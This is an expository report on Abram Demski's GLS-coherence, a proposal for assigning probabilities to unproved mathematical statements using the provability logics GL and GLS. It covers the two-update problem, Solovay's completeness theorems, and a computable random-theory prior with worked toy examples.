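# GLS-coherence: using provability logic to constrain beliefs about unproved mathematics

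## Background: probabilities for mathematical statements

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth or falsity is fixed by mathematics but which nobody has worked out. Unlike someone unsure about tomorrow's weather, someone unsure whether a large number is prime already has all the information needed to settle the question and lacks only the time to calculate. GLS-coherence is a condition on the probabilities such a reasoner assigns to mathematical statements. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, proposed it in 2016. Its central idea is that an agent can learn that a statement has a proof in the same way it learns any other fact.

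### A digit nobody has computed

Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for the 10^100th digit of π. In the binary version of the question, the answer is either 0 or 1. A short program would print the digit if it ran long enough, but no existing computer could finish running it.

Now suppose someone offers, for $4, a ticket that pays $10 if the digit is 1. An agent that cares only about expected money will buy the ticket if it puts the probability of a 1 above 0.4 and decline if it puts it below. Most people would say 1/2 and buy. But in textbook probability theory, every logical consequence of one's assumptions has probability 1, and the value of the digit is a consequence of the axioms of arithmetic. The probability must therefore be 0 or 1, and an agent that cannot find out the digit does not know which to use.

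Assigning a probability of 1/2 to a claim about a single digit is easy. The agent's probabilities must also be consistent with each other, so "this digit and the next are both 1" should not be more probable than "this digit is 1". Most of the difficulty is in the rule the agent needs for updating its probabilities when a calculation finishes or when somebody shows it a proof of a related statement.

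### Peano arithmetic and coherence

This report uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for the natural numbers. It has axioms for addition and multiplication, and an induction principle for proving statements about all numbers at once. A sentence that PA proves is a theorem. A sentence whose negation is a theorem is refutable (Demski calls it an "anti-theorem"). The remaining sentences are undecidable. Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, some sentences are undecidable, including the one that expresses PA's own consistency. The sentence about the digit of π is decidable, because a complete run of the digit program amounts to a PA proof of either the sentence or its negation. The only obstacle is the length of the run. The discussion below assumes that PA is consistent and that its theorems are true.

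Write P(x) for the probability that the agent gives to the sentence x. P is coherent with respect to PA if it meets two conditions:

- If PA proves x, then P(x) = 1.
- If PA proves that x and y cannot both be true, then P(x ∨ y) = P(x) + P(y), where x ∨ y means "x or y".

Several familiar rules follow. Since x and its negation ¬x exclude each other and "x or ¬x" is a theorem, P(x) + P(¬x) = 1, so refutable sentences get probability 0. If PA proves that x implies y, then x and ¬y exclude each other, so P(x) + P(¬y) ≤ 1 and hence P(x) ≤ P(y). Sentences that PA proves equivalent therefore get equal probabilities.

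Demski's *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* uses an equivalent list of conditions due to the computer scientist Paul Christiano, and reports his proof that P is coherent exactly when it comes from a probability distribution over models. A model here is a complete mathematical world in which every axiom holds and every sentence is either true or false. P(x) is the probability that x is true in a model drawn from the distribution. This makes coherence a demanding condition. PA proves what the digit of π is, so all the models agree about it, and a coherent agent has no uncertainty about the digit.

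### No computable assignment is coherent with PA

No program can compute a coherent P, however slowly. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, one of Demski's posts on GLS-coherence, gives the reason: the theorems and the refutable sentences of PA are recursively inseparable. That is, no program that always halts accepts every theorem and rejects every refutable sentence.

Suppose P is coherent and computable, so that a program can calculate P(x) to within any given margin of error. Then another program can sort sentences by calculating P(x) to within 1/4 and outputting "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. If x is a theorem, P(x) is 1, so the result is at least 3/4 and the output is "yes". If x is refutable, P(x) is 0, so the result is at most 1/4 and the output is "no". If x is undecidable, either output is acceptable. The sorting program always halts, so it separates theorems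 from refutable sentences.

To show that no program can do this, let S be any program that always halts with "yes" or "no". Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences yields a sentence d that PA proves equivalent to "S outputs 'no' on d". If S outputs "no" on d, then PA can verify that finite computation, so it proves d, and S has put a theorem on the "no" side. If S outputs "yes" on d, PA can verify that too, so it proves ¬d, and S has put a refutable sentence on the "yes" side.

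This is stronger than the better-known fact that no program can decide which sentences are theorems. Undecidability alone would not rule out a program that gets all theorems and all refutable sentences right and guesses about the rest, and such a program is all a coherent P would need to supply. The proof uses additivity only to give refutable sentences probability 0. Without that requirement, a program could give every sentence probability 1 and get all the theorems right. The sorting program still works if 1 and 0 are replaced by 0.9 and 0.1, so every computable assignment gives some theorem less than 0.9 or some refutable sentence more than 0.1.

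There are two natural ways to respond to this. One is to compute a sequence of approximations P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each taking account of more proofs than the last, that converges to a coherent P in the limit. No program can then report how close the current number for an arbitrary sentence is to its final value, since that would make P computable. The other is to ask for coherence with a weaker logic whose theorems a program can recognise. Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", is the obvious candidate. GLS, a logic of true statements about what PA can prove, is richer. Demski tried approximation first, and the trouble he had with it led him to GLS.

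### The two-update problem

Demski and his collaborator Scott Garrabrant wanted a reasonable way to assign probabilities to sentences that a given set of axioms neither proves nor disproves. They noticed that each of their proposals allowed two ways of learning a sentence x, which gave different results. An agent could use Bayesian conditioning on x, discarding the possibilities where x is false and rescaling the rest, or it could add x to the axioms and construct the probabilities again from scratch.

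A toy case makes the gap visible. Demski's own prior, stripped to its core, draws sentences at random and keeps each one that does not contradict those already kept. Let the only sentences in the draw be a, ¬a, b and ¬b, all equally likely. The four combinations of truth values for a and b then have probability 1/4 each. Conditioning on "a or b" removes the combination where both are false and leaves the other three at 1/3 each, so the probability of a becomes 2/3. Now make "a or b" an axiom before drawing anything:

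| First sentence drawn | Chance | Probability of a afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | 1 |
| ¬a | 1/4 | 0 (the axiom then forces b) |
| b | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| ¬b | 1/4 | 1 (the axiom then forces a) |

The total is 1/4 + 0 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 5/8. Conditioning divides the weight of the excluded combination evenly among the three remaining combinations, while the axiom moves all of it to the two in which exactly one of a and b is true.

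Defining "the probabilities given these axioms" as the result of conditioning on them would remove the disagreement. Demski considers this for finite sets of axioms (infinite sets, such as PA's, bring a further complication) but thinks it misses the point, because the second kind of learning comes back when the agent meets a proof. An approximating program runs a theorem prover alongside its random draws. When the prover finds a contradiction in a set of sentences that the program had kept, the program discards the set, and the probabilities change without any conditioning. According to Demski's *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, the two-update problem is that every system of logical probabilities up to then seemed to have a non-Bayesian "second update" that adjusts beliefs in response to proofs.

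This may not be a problem, since Demski grants that taking in a proof might simply be a different operation from taking in an observation. The best reason to worry is a puzzle that Christiano called the paradox of ignorance, from a 2014 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Two agents want to know whether every number has some property that a program can check case by case. Every number does have it, but PA cannot prove the general statement. Both agents use the same definition of P and the same axioms, and both can consult a machine that checks individual cases, more and more slowly as the numbers grow. They differ only in that one has far more computing power for approximating P.

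The powerful agent has already proved the small cases, so they have probability 1 and it learns nothing when the machine confirms them. It has to wait for the large, slow cases. The weak agent has proved almost nothing, so ordinary conditioning on each small case the machine reports can raise its probability for the general statement. Extra computing power seems to have left the powerful agent with less evidence, and it is odd for a proof to count differently depending on whose computer found it. The paradox would go away if proving a case internally raised the probability of the general statement as much as conditioning on the machine's report does. Demski thinks that is harder to arrange than it sounds, but adds that the scenario is far from a formal proof that anything is wrong.

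An obvious remedy is to make the second update Bayesian too, by starting with a prior that includes no logic and conditioning it on logical facts as the theorem prover finds them. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* uses the simplest version, in which every sentence has probability 1/2 independently of all the others. Even "x or y" has probability 1/2 and is independent of x until a proof connects them. Suppose the prover shows that x implies z, where z has not appeared in any earlier proof. The agent must rule out the cases where x is true and z is false. Those were half of the cases where x is true, so the odds of x fall by half, from 1:1 to 1:2. If the prover instead shows that z implies x, the odds of x double.

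Both kinds of proof are trivial to produce, because for any y, x implies "x or y", and "x and y" implies x. Ten proofs of the first kind take the odds of x to 1:1024, though they contain no information about x. If a sentence never gets a proof or a refutation, its probability can settle only at 0 or 1, if it settles at all, and the order of the proof search can determine which. A usable prior would have to change less and less as such implications accumulate, but this one changes by the same factor every time.

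Demski next tries a more sophisticated starting point, the Solomonoff distribution. This distribution comes from feeding random bits to a universal computer, whose output is read here as a list of truth values, one for each sentence in turn. The logically consistent lists have total probability zero, because a machine guaranteed to produce one could be used to complete PA, which no program can do. Bayes' rule therefore cannot be used to condition on consistency. Benja Fallenstein suggested giving the machines an oracle for the halting problem, which lets them recognise logical implication. Consistent lists then have positive probability and conditioning works, but no ordinary computer can even approximate the resulting distribution.

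So the prior has to leave enough of arithmetic uncertain for a program to compute it, but conditioning it on news of a proof must still have the same effect as the second update. Demski's GLS-based prior is an attempt to meet both requirements. In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen credits logical induction, a later method for assigning probabilities to unproved sentences, with solving much of logical uncertainty, but still considers how to update on logical facts a gap in basic understanding.

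### Where the proposal came from

Demski developed GLS-coherence in posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical research, in the first half of 2016. MIRI's February 2016 newsletter lists a preparatory post on betting arguments for logical uncertainty as new on the forum. The March issue lists *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, where the prior built on GLS first appears. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone who picks the right true theorems can push such a prior's beliefs up or down. It appeared after *Naturalistic Logical Updates* and no later than 20 May 2016, the date of a follow-up to it. Demski published his own doubts in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* on 18 June. The link list under *An Untrollable Mathematician* dates the trolling post to 28 January 2018, but this must be the date of a repost, since the follow-ups are from 2016.

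## The provability logics GL and GLS

To condition on the fact that a sentence has a proof, an agent needs another sentence that states this fact. Gödel showed how to write such sentences in the language of arithmetic. GL and GLS are logics for reasoning with them. GL covers what PA can prove about provability in PA, and GLS covers what is true about it.

### Provability as a statement about numbers

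Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so each can have a code number, called its Gödel number. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can determine whether p codes a correct PA proof of the formula with code n. A formula of arithmetic can describe what the program does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* writes this formula as Proof(p, n). The provability predicate Prov(n) is "there is a number p such that Proof(p, n)", and □x is short for Prov applied to the code of x.

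□x is an ordinary sentence about the natural numbers, and PA may or may not prove it. It means only that a proof of x exists, without specifying one, whereas Sergei Artemov's logic of explicit proofs has statements of the form "t is a proof of x".

If x is a theorem of PA, some number codes a proof of it. PA can verify that this number codes a proof of x, so PA proves □x. If x is not a theorem, no number codes a proof, but checking numbers one at a time would never establish this.

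The logician Martin Löb picked out three properties of the predicate that are enough for most reasoning about it. Here A and B are any sentences:

1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. PA proves □A → □□A.

Property 1 applies only to theorems. It does not make "A → □A" a theorem, and when A is true but undecidable, "A → □A" is false. Property 3 is property 1 expressed as a theorem of PA.

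### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let ⊥ be some fixed false sentence, such as 0 = 1. From ⊥ everything follows, so PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove ⊥, and the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses PA's consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that PA, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency. With ⊢ for "proves":

If PA ⊢ ¬□⊥, then PA ⊢ ⊥.

The consistency of PA is a general statement like those in Christiano's paradox of ignorance. PA proves of each number that it does not code a proof of ⊥, but does not prove that no number does.

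The theorem also implies that PA never proves any sentence to be unprovable in PA (assuming, as before, that PA is consistent). If PA proved ¬□x for some sentence x, it would also prove ¬□⊥, which the theorem rules out, because PA can verify that a proof of ⊥ would yield a proof of x. An agent whose only evidence is a stream of PA theorems will therefore never see ¬□x for any x, though it may see □x for many x.

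Löb's theorem came out of a question by Leon Henkin. Gödel had studied a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability. Does PA prove it? Löb showed that it does, and that only half of the equivalence matters:

If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

The reflection axiom □A → A, "if A is provable then A", is true for every A because PA's theorems are true. Surprisingly, PA proves this axiom only when it also proves A. Gödel's second theorem is the case where A is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥.

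The proof is short. Suppose PA proves □A → A.

- Gödel's method for self-reference supplies a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to □B → A.
- By properties 1 and 2, PA proves that □B implies □(□B → A), and hence that □B implies □□B → □A.
- By property 3, □B also implies □□B. So PA proves □B → □A.
- Together with the assumption □A → A, this gives □B → A.
- But □B → A is equivalent to B, so PA proves B. By property 1 it proves □B, and from □B and □B → A it proves A.

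PA can carry out this argument about itself, and the result is a theorem of PA for every A: □(□A → A) → □A.

### The logic GL

GL, named after Gödel and Löb, keeps the part of this reasoning that does not depend on what the sentences are about. Its formulas consist of letters p, q and so on, the constant ⊥, the propositional connectives and □. Its axioms are all formulas of three kinds:

- propositional tautologies,
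- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the distribution axiom,
- □(□A → A) → □A, Löb's axiom.

GL has two inference rules. Modus ponens derives B from A and A → B. Necessitation derives the theorem □A from a theorem A.

Necessitation and distribution are Löb's properties 1 and 2 in modal form. Property 3, □A → □□A, doesn't need a separate axiom because GL proves it. Let C be "A and □A". GL proves A → (□C → C), since □C implies □A, and A and □A together give C. By necessitation and distribution, □A → □(□C → C). Löb's axiom then gives □A → □C, and □C implies □□A.

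To connect GL with arithmetic, choose a sentence of arithmetic for each letter and replace □ by the provability predicate. Logicians call such a choice a realization or an interpretation. "Reading" will do here. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that

GL ⊢ A if and only if PA proves A under every reading of its letters.

One direction is easy because PA proves every reading of the axioms, and the rules lead from theorems of PA to theorems of PA. The other direction means that GL contains every general principle about provability that PA proves and that can be stated with propositional connectives and boxes.

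If GL does not prove a formula, then PA fails to prove some reading of it, but PA may still prove other readings for reasons that involve actual arithmetic. For example, GL does not prove □p → p, though PA proves it when p is 0 = 0. GL contains no arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 1 = 3 can appear in it only as two unrelated letters.

### Deciding what GL proves

A program can settle whether GL proves a given formula by searching for a counterexample among finite Kripke models. Each model is a diagram of finitely many points, called worlds, with arrows between some of them. No arrow leads from a world to itself, and if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, then one also leads from u to w. Each letter is true or false at each world. The connectives work as usual, and □A is true at a world when A is true at every world its arrows reach, so at a world with no outgoing arrows, □A is true for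 every A, even ⊥.

GL proves a formula exactly when the formula is true at every world of every such diagram. Smejda's thesis *Provability Logic* (2011), which follows Solovay's paper closely, shows that if a formula of length n fails in any diagram, it fails in one with at most 2ⁿ worlds. We can therefore decide whether GL proves a formula by checking finitely many diagrams. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that a careful search can solve it using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and that no other problem solvable within such a limit is harder.

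Solovay's proof turns a diagram into a reading. If GL does not prove A, then A is false at some world of some diagram. We keep only that world, which we call world 1, and the worlds it reaches, then add a world 0 with arrows to all the others. Next we define a program that starts at 0 and searches through PA proofs. It moves along an arrow to a world z only when it finds a proof that it will not stay at z for good. This definition is circular, but the method used to construct self-referential sentences also works for programs.

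The program must settle somewhere, because the arrows never lead back. It never leaves 0, because settling at any other world would mean it had found a proof of something false. PA cannot prove that it never leaves 0, however. We read each letter p as "the program settles at a world where p is true". PA then proves that if the program settles at world 1, the reading of A is false. PA cannot prove that the program does not settle at 1, because such a proof would send it there, so PA cannot prove the reading of A.

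### GLS and the missing rule

GLS adds the reflection axiom and drops a rule. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2026), in *Uniform Lyndon Interpolation via Non-wellfounded Proofs*, define it as the smallest set of formulas that

- contains every theorem of GL,
- contains □A → A for every A,
- is closed under modus ponens.

Some authors call the same logic S or G′. It has no necessitation rule of its own. GL's theorems still come with their boxes, since GL has already applied the rule to them, but nobody may put a box in front of something that depends on the reflection axiom. With necessitation, GLS would prove everything:

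1. □(□A → A), by necessitation from the reflection axiom.
2. □A, by Löb's axiom from line 1.
3. A, by the reflection axiom from line 2.

Since A was arbitrary, it could be ⊥.

GLS omits necessitation because □ still means provability in PA, not provability in GLS. Every instance of the reflection axiom □A → A is true, but PA does not prove all of them, so □(□A → A) does not follow from □A → A. Without necessitation, GLS proves only truths. Every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA under any arithmetical interpretation and is therefore true, every instance of reflection is true, and modus ponens preserves truth. Since ⊥ is false, GLS does not prove it.

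Solovay's second theorem is that nothing true is missing either:

GLS ⊢ A if and only if A is true under every reading of its letters.

Here "true" means true of the ordinary natural numbers. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (Onoprienko and Vereshchagin, 2026) arrives at the same two logics by interpreting in arithmetic a richer language, which has separate formulas for problems and for propositions. The valid propositions essentially form GL if validity requires a proof in PA, and GLS if it requires only truth.

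Demski's prior respects GLS rather than GL because conditioning on □x should make the agent believe x, and only GLS has the axiom □x → x. That reason is enough, but *Naturalistic Logical Updates* adds a second one, which is mistaken. The post takes necessitation to mean that anything true must be provable, and infers that a prior coherent with GL would wrongly treat every sentence as provable or refutable. Necessitation applies only to theorems, and GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this fact, together with Solovay's first theorem, to show that PA has undecidable sentences.

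### Deciding what GLS proves

The reflection axiom has infinitely many instances, so it is not obvious that a program can recognise GLS's theorems. It can, because only a few instances matter for any one formula. Take each part of A that has the form □B, and write S(A) for the conjunction of the corresponding sentences □B → B. Then

GLS ⊢ A if and only if GL ⊢ S(A) → A.

Kashima and Kato (2023), in *Semantical cut-elimination for the provability logic of true arithmetic*, call this equivalence well known. The right-to-left direction is immediate because GLS proves everything GL does and has each conjunct of S(A) as an axiom, so A follows by modus ponens.

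For the other direction, suppose GL does not prove S(A) → A. Then some diagram has a world 1 where S(A) is true and A is false. Build Solovay's program for this diagram, giving the letters the same truth values at world 0 as at world 1. The program in fact stays at 0. Because S(A) holds at 1, every part of A has the same truth value in arithmetic as at world 1. S(A) is needed for the boxed parts. If □B is true at 1, then B is true at all the worlds that 1 reaches and, by reflection, at 1 as well. So B's reading holds wherever the program might settle, including 0. PA can verify this and thus proves the reading of B, so the reading of □B is true. A's reading is therefore false, and since GLS proves only truths, it does not prove A.

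Now try the procedure on ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. Its only boxed part is □⊥, so S(A) is □⊥ → ⊥, and the question is whether GL proves

(□⊥ → ⊥) → ¬□⊥.

Both sides of the main arrow are the same statement in different notation, so this is a tautology. GL proves it, and GLS proves ¬□⊥. GL does not prove ¬□⊥, because in a diagram with a single world and no arrows, □⊥ is true and ¬□⊥ is false. Arbital, an online mathematics encyclopedia, gives the argument without diagrams. If we treat every formula that begins with □ as true, then all of GL's theorems are true but ¬□⊥ is false.

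GLS proves ¬□⊥ but not □¬□⊥. The boxed subformulas of □¬□⊥ are □¬□⊥ itself and □⊥. The instance of □B → B for □⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which implies the other instance, so GLS proves □¬□⊥ only if GL proves ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥. This implication fails in a model with two worlds and a single arrow, from the first to the second. The second world has no arrows out, so □⊥ is true there. At the first world, □⊥ is false, so ¬□⊥ is true, but □¬□⊥ is false because ¬□⊥ fails at the second world. In fact, GLS proves ¬□¬□⊥, since □¬□⊥ → □⊥ is an instance of Löb's axiom and GLS proves ¬□⊥.

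The same method settles the other formulas in this table:

| Formula | Meaning | GL proves it | GLS proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| □p → □□p | Provable sentences are provably provable | yes | yes |
| □p → p | Provable sentences are true | no | yes |
| ¬□⊥ | PA is consistent | no | yes |
| □¬□⊥ | PA proves its own consistency | no | no |
| p → □p | True sentences are provable | no | no |
| □p ∨ □¬p | Every sentence is provable or refutable | no | no |

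The test for GLS costs little more than the test for GL, because S(A) has at most one conjunct for each box in A.

GLS thus proves something that PA cannot. Demski, replying to a comment on his post, compared his GLS-based system to using PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" to reason about PA, only much more restricted. It is more restricted because GLS contains no arithmetic, but GLS also proves things about provability that PA plus this axiom does not. Applying reflection twice takes □□⊥ to □⊥ and then to ⊥, so GLS proves ¬□□⊥, which means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. The two-world diagram shows that GL does not prove ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥. This formula has no letters, so it has only one reading, and by Solovay's first theorem PA does not prove it. Therefore PA plus "PA is consistent" does not prove ¬□□⊥.

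These results depend on leaving quantifiers ("for every number" and "there is a number") out of the modal language. Smejda also covers the logics that result from adding them. For those logics, no axiom system generates exactly the formulas that PA proves under every reading, and none generates exactly those that are true under every reading. A program that applies GLS to sentences of arithmetic has to treat a quantified sentence as a single letter, unless the sentence is one of the provability statements that □ abbreviates.

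## What GLS-coherence requires, and a prior that meets it

The formulas of GLS are made of letters, while the agent's beliefs are about sentences of arithmetic. So we need a translation between them before we can ask whether those beliefs respect GLS.

### Turning sentences into modal formulas

Take a sentence of PA and read it from the outside in. If its outermost operation is a propositional connective, or the provability predicate applied to the code of some sentence, leave that operation alone and look inside. If it is anything else, such as a quantifier or an equation, replace the whole expression with a letter. Identical expressions get the same letter, in this sentence and in every other. The one exception is the fixed false sentence chosen as ⊥, which stays ⊥. So

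1 + 1 = 2 → □(1 + 1 = 2 ∨ ∀n n = n)

becomes p → □(p ∨ q).

Write M(x) for the modal formula that comes from the sentence x. An assignment P of probabilities to the sentences of PA is GLS-coherent if it meets two conditions:

- If GLS proves M(x), then P(x) = 1.
- If GLS proves that M(x) and M(y) cannot both be true, then P(x ∨ y) = P(x) + P(y).

This is the earlier definition of coherence with GLS in the place of PA, and the familiar rules follow as before: P(x) + P(¬x) = 1, and P(x) ≤ P(y) whenever GLS proves that x implies y. (From here on, "GLS proves x" is short for "GLS proves M(x)".)

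The translation discards everything specific to numbers. Demski's example is ∀x.x=x and ∀y.y=y. These sentences differ only in the name of a variable, but they are different expressions, so the translation assigns them different letters and GLS does not prove them equivalent. A GLS-coherent agent may give one of them probability 0.9 and the other 0.2. It may think "every number is even or odd" more likely than "7 is even or odd". It may even be certain that 1 + 1 = 3.

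The translation also loses self-reference. PA proves Gödel's sentence g equivalent to ¬□g, but g refers to itself through a description instead of its code number, so the translation turns it into a bare letter. Even so, g can be derived in GLS from □(g ↔ ¬□g), which says that PA proves the equivalence. Suppose □(g ↔ ¬□g) is true. By reflection, the equivalence holds. If □g were true, g would be true by reflection, and then ¬□g would be true, a contradiction. So □g is false, and therefore g is true. Every GLS-coherent P must then satisfy P(g) ≥ P(□(g ↔ ¬□g)).

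Just as coherence with PA amounts to a distribution over models of PA, GLS-coherence amounts to a distribution over complete lists of truth values, one for each sentence, from which GLS derives no contradiction. Demski calls these lists impossible possible worlds. In some of them PA proves 1 + 1 = 3, and there 1 + 1 = 3 is also true and PA does not prove its negation, because GLS requires both. These worlds can be wrong about which sentences have proofs, but they all satisfy the general laws of provability.

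*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel 2026) shows that putting more arithmetic into the condition can quickly make it impossible to compute a probability assignment P that meets it. The paper starts from a framework due to Gaifman and Snir, which gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and requires the probability of "some number is F" to be the limit of the probabilities of "0 is F, or 1 is F, …, or n is F". No formula of arithmetic can define such a P, because "P(x) = 1" would then define arithmetical truth, and Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. It follows that no program can compute P either. If the framework uses provability instead of truth, some assignments become definable but none is computable. GLS-coherence is a much weaker requirement, as it places no condition on quantifiers.

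### What follows for the probabilities

GLS proves □x → x, so P(□x) ≤ P(x). The same axiom for ¬x gives P(□¬x) ≤ P(¬x). Subtracting both sides from 1 turns this into P(x) ≤ P(◊x), where ◊x is short for ¬□¬x, "PA does not refute x". Together:

P(□x) ≤ P(x) ≤ P(◊x).

The distance between the two ends, P(◊x) − P(□x), is the probability the agent gives to x being undecidable, because it equals 1 − P(□¬x) − P(□x) and GLS proves that □x and □¬x exclude each other. If the agent gives 0.3 to PA proving x and 0.5 to PA refuting it, then P(x) lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Its exact value depends on how the agent divides the remaining 0.2, the probability that PA does neither, between x and ¬x. If the agent is certain that PA can settle a question, like the digit of π, the distance is zero and P(x) = P(□x).

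Some other probabilities come out the same for every GLS-coherent agent:

- P(□⊥) = 0, because GLS proves ¬□⊥.
- P(□□x) = P(□x), because GL proves □x → □□x and the reflection axiom gives the converse.
- P(□◊x) = 0 for every x, because PA never proves a sentence unprovable. (GL's version of this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is □◊A → □B for any A and B.)

So the agent can be nearly certain that PA does not refute x while giving no probability at all to PA proving as much.

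The reflection axioms themselves show the same gap. Each of them has probability 1. To find the probability that PA proves one of them, note that x implies □x → x by propositional logic alone, so a proof of x yields a proof of □x → x, and GL proves □x → □(□x → x). Löb's axiom is the converse. Hence

P(□(□x → x)) = P(□x).

A GLS-coherent agent is certain of every sentence of the form □x → x, and in that sense is certain that PA is sound. If it gives probability 0.3 to PA proving x, it also gives exactly 0.3 to PA proving □x → x. When x is ⊥, □x → x is the statement that PA is consistent. The agent is certain that this statement is true and certain that PA does not prove it.

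Löb's theorem is no threat to this combination, as Demski notes, because □ still means provability in PA and not the agent's own certainty.

### A theory drawn at random

All this would be of little use if every GLS-coherent assignment were uncomputable. Demski got a computable one by changing a single step in his older prior, the one that draws sentences at random and keeps the consistent ones. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), had drawn them from a random grammar, which chooses each piece of syntax with some fixed chance, and had tested for contradictions in full first-order logic. The GLS version only replaces the test:

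1. Choose a computable distribution μ that gives every sentence of PA positive weight. The random grammar will do. It gives long sentences less weight than short ones.
2. Start with an empty list.
3. Draw a sentence from μ. Join it by "and" to everything on the list, translate the result, and test whether GLS proves its negation. If so, discard the sentence. If not, add it to the list.
4. Repeat step 3 forever.

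P(x) is the chance that x gets onto the list at some point.

The test in step 3 always finishes because the equivalence in Kashima and Kato turns a question about GLS into one about GL, and finite diagrams settle questions about GL.

### Why the prior is coherent and computable

The key fact in the proof is that if a list is consistent under GLS, at least one of the two lists made by adding x or adding ¬x is also consistent. Otherwise GLS could refute both extended lists, and so could refute the original list using only propositional logic and modus ponens.

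So as long as neither x nor ¬x is on the list, at least one of them is still eligible. Let m be the smaller of μ(x) and μ(¬x). Each draw then has a chance of at least m of adding one of them, so the chance that neither is on the list after n draws is at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Since x and ¬x can never both be on the list, it eventually contains exactly one of them, with probability 1.

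GLS-coherence follows quickly:

- If GLS proves x, then ¬x contradicts GLS by itself and never gets on. So x does, and P(x) = 1.
- Suppose GLS proves that x and y exclude each other. If either gets on, ¬(x ∨ y) is no longer eligible, so x ∨ y gets on. If neither does, ¬x and ¬y are both on the list and keep x ∨ y off. So x ∨ y gets on exactly when one of x and y does. They never both do, which means the chances add.

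Since GLS includes propositional logic, P is also propositionally coherent. Demski had found in earlier work that without propositional coherence, P(x given x) could differ from 1, and conditional probabilities could depend on the order of two pieces of evidence.

To compute P(x) with an error of at most 2ε, we choose n large enough that (1 − m)ⁿ < ε, and then a finite set F of sentences that carries all but ε/n of the weight of μ. A program can go through every sequence of n draws from F, apply the GLS test at each draw, and add up the probabilities of the sequences that put x on the list. This total leaves out two groups of sequences: those with a draw from outside F, and those in which x gets on the list only after the nth draw. Each group has total probability at most ε.

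The 2012 version satisfies the same bound on the number of draws, but it has no test that always finishes. A program can only approximate it by searching longer and longer for contradictions, and nobody can say in general how long is enough. The forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later variant by Fallenstein, Demski and a co-author that has the same problem. This variant draws whole programs, treats each one's output as a batch of sentences, and needs a halting oracle to decide whether to accept the batch.

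*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) argues that, in general, convergence to a coherent distribution guarantees little about the approximations an agent has at any finite time. The GLS prior avoids this problem because a program can compute its coherent probabilities to any accuracy. The tradeoff is that the agent starts out ignorant of arithmetic and has to learn which sentences PA proves.

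An agent with this prior can learn any theorem t of PA by conditioning on □t. Any sentence x that GLS does not refute has P(x) ≥ μ(x), because x might be the first sentence drawn. GLS never refutes a true sentence, and t and □t are both true, so both have positive probability.

### A toy run

Let x be an equation that translates to a letter, and suppose the only sentences in the draw are x, ¬x, □x and ¬□x, with equal weight. The reflection axiom excludes one combination, □x with ¬x.

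| First sentence drawn | Chance | What GLS then forces | Probability of x afterwards | Probability of □x afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/4 | nothing more | 1 | 1/2 |
| ¬x | 1/4 | ¬□x | 0 | 0 |
| □x | 1/4 | x | 1 | 1 |
| ¬□x | 1/4 | nothing more | 1/2 | 0 |

Averaging the columns gives P(x) = 5/8 and P(□x) = 3/8. Without the reflection axiom, x and □x would be independent, with probability 1/2 each. ¬x and □x would then occur together with probability 1/4, half of it from runs that reach ¬x first and half from runs that reach □x first. With the axiom, the runs that reach ¬x first end with □x false, and those that reach □x first end with x true. The axiom therefore raises P(x) by 1/8 and lowers P(□x) by 1/8.

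The drop in P(□x) makes sense, since provability is a stronger condition than truth. The rise in P(x) looks suspicious, because the reflection axioms apply equally to x and ¬x and give no reason to favour either. The rise comes from leaving □¬x off the list, so the agent in this run can consider that x has a proof, which would make x true, but not that x has a refutation.

Put □¬x and ¬□¬x into the draw, so that there are six sentences with weight 1/6 each. Everything is now symmetrical between x and ¬x, so P(x) = 1/2. To find P(□x), go through the first draws again:

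- After x, the only open question is □x against ¬□x, so □x has probability 1/2.
- After □x, it has probability 1.
- After ¬□¬x, the four sentences of the smaller run are left, and □x has probability 3/8.
- After ¬x, ¬□x or □¬x, it has probability 0.

The average is (1/2 + 1 + 3/8)/6 = 5/16. By symmetry, P(□¬x) is also 5/16, so the probability that x is undecidable is 3/8. The inequalities become 5/16 ≤ 1/2 ≤ 11/16.

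### Convergence, conjectures and running time

The proof above covers only the prior, not what happens to P as the agent conditions on the provability of more and more theorems. When Demski presented the construction, he said he had not shown that the probabilities converge to anything coherent. It later turned out that a badly chosen order of theorems can keep them from converging.

There was already a reason to worry, because if the theorems of PA are listed one after another, the prior probability that the first n are all true goes to zero as n grows. This happens for the same reason that the logically consistent lists have total probability zero under the Solomonoff distribution. Every conditional probability the agent uses is then a ratio of two numbers that both shrink towards zero. *Logical Induction* (2016) warns that such ratios may misbehave when an agent conditions a universal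 semimeasure, a close relative of the Solomonoff distribution, on more axioms of PA each day. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that a computable prior of this kind does not contain even one correct hypothesis.

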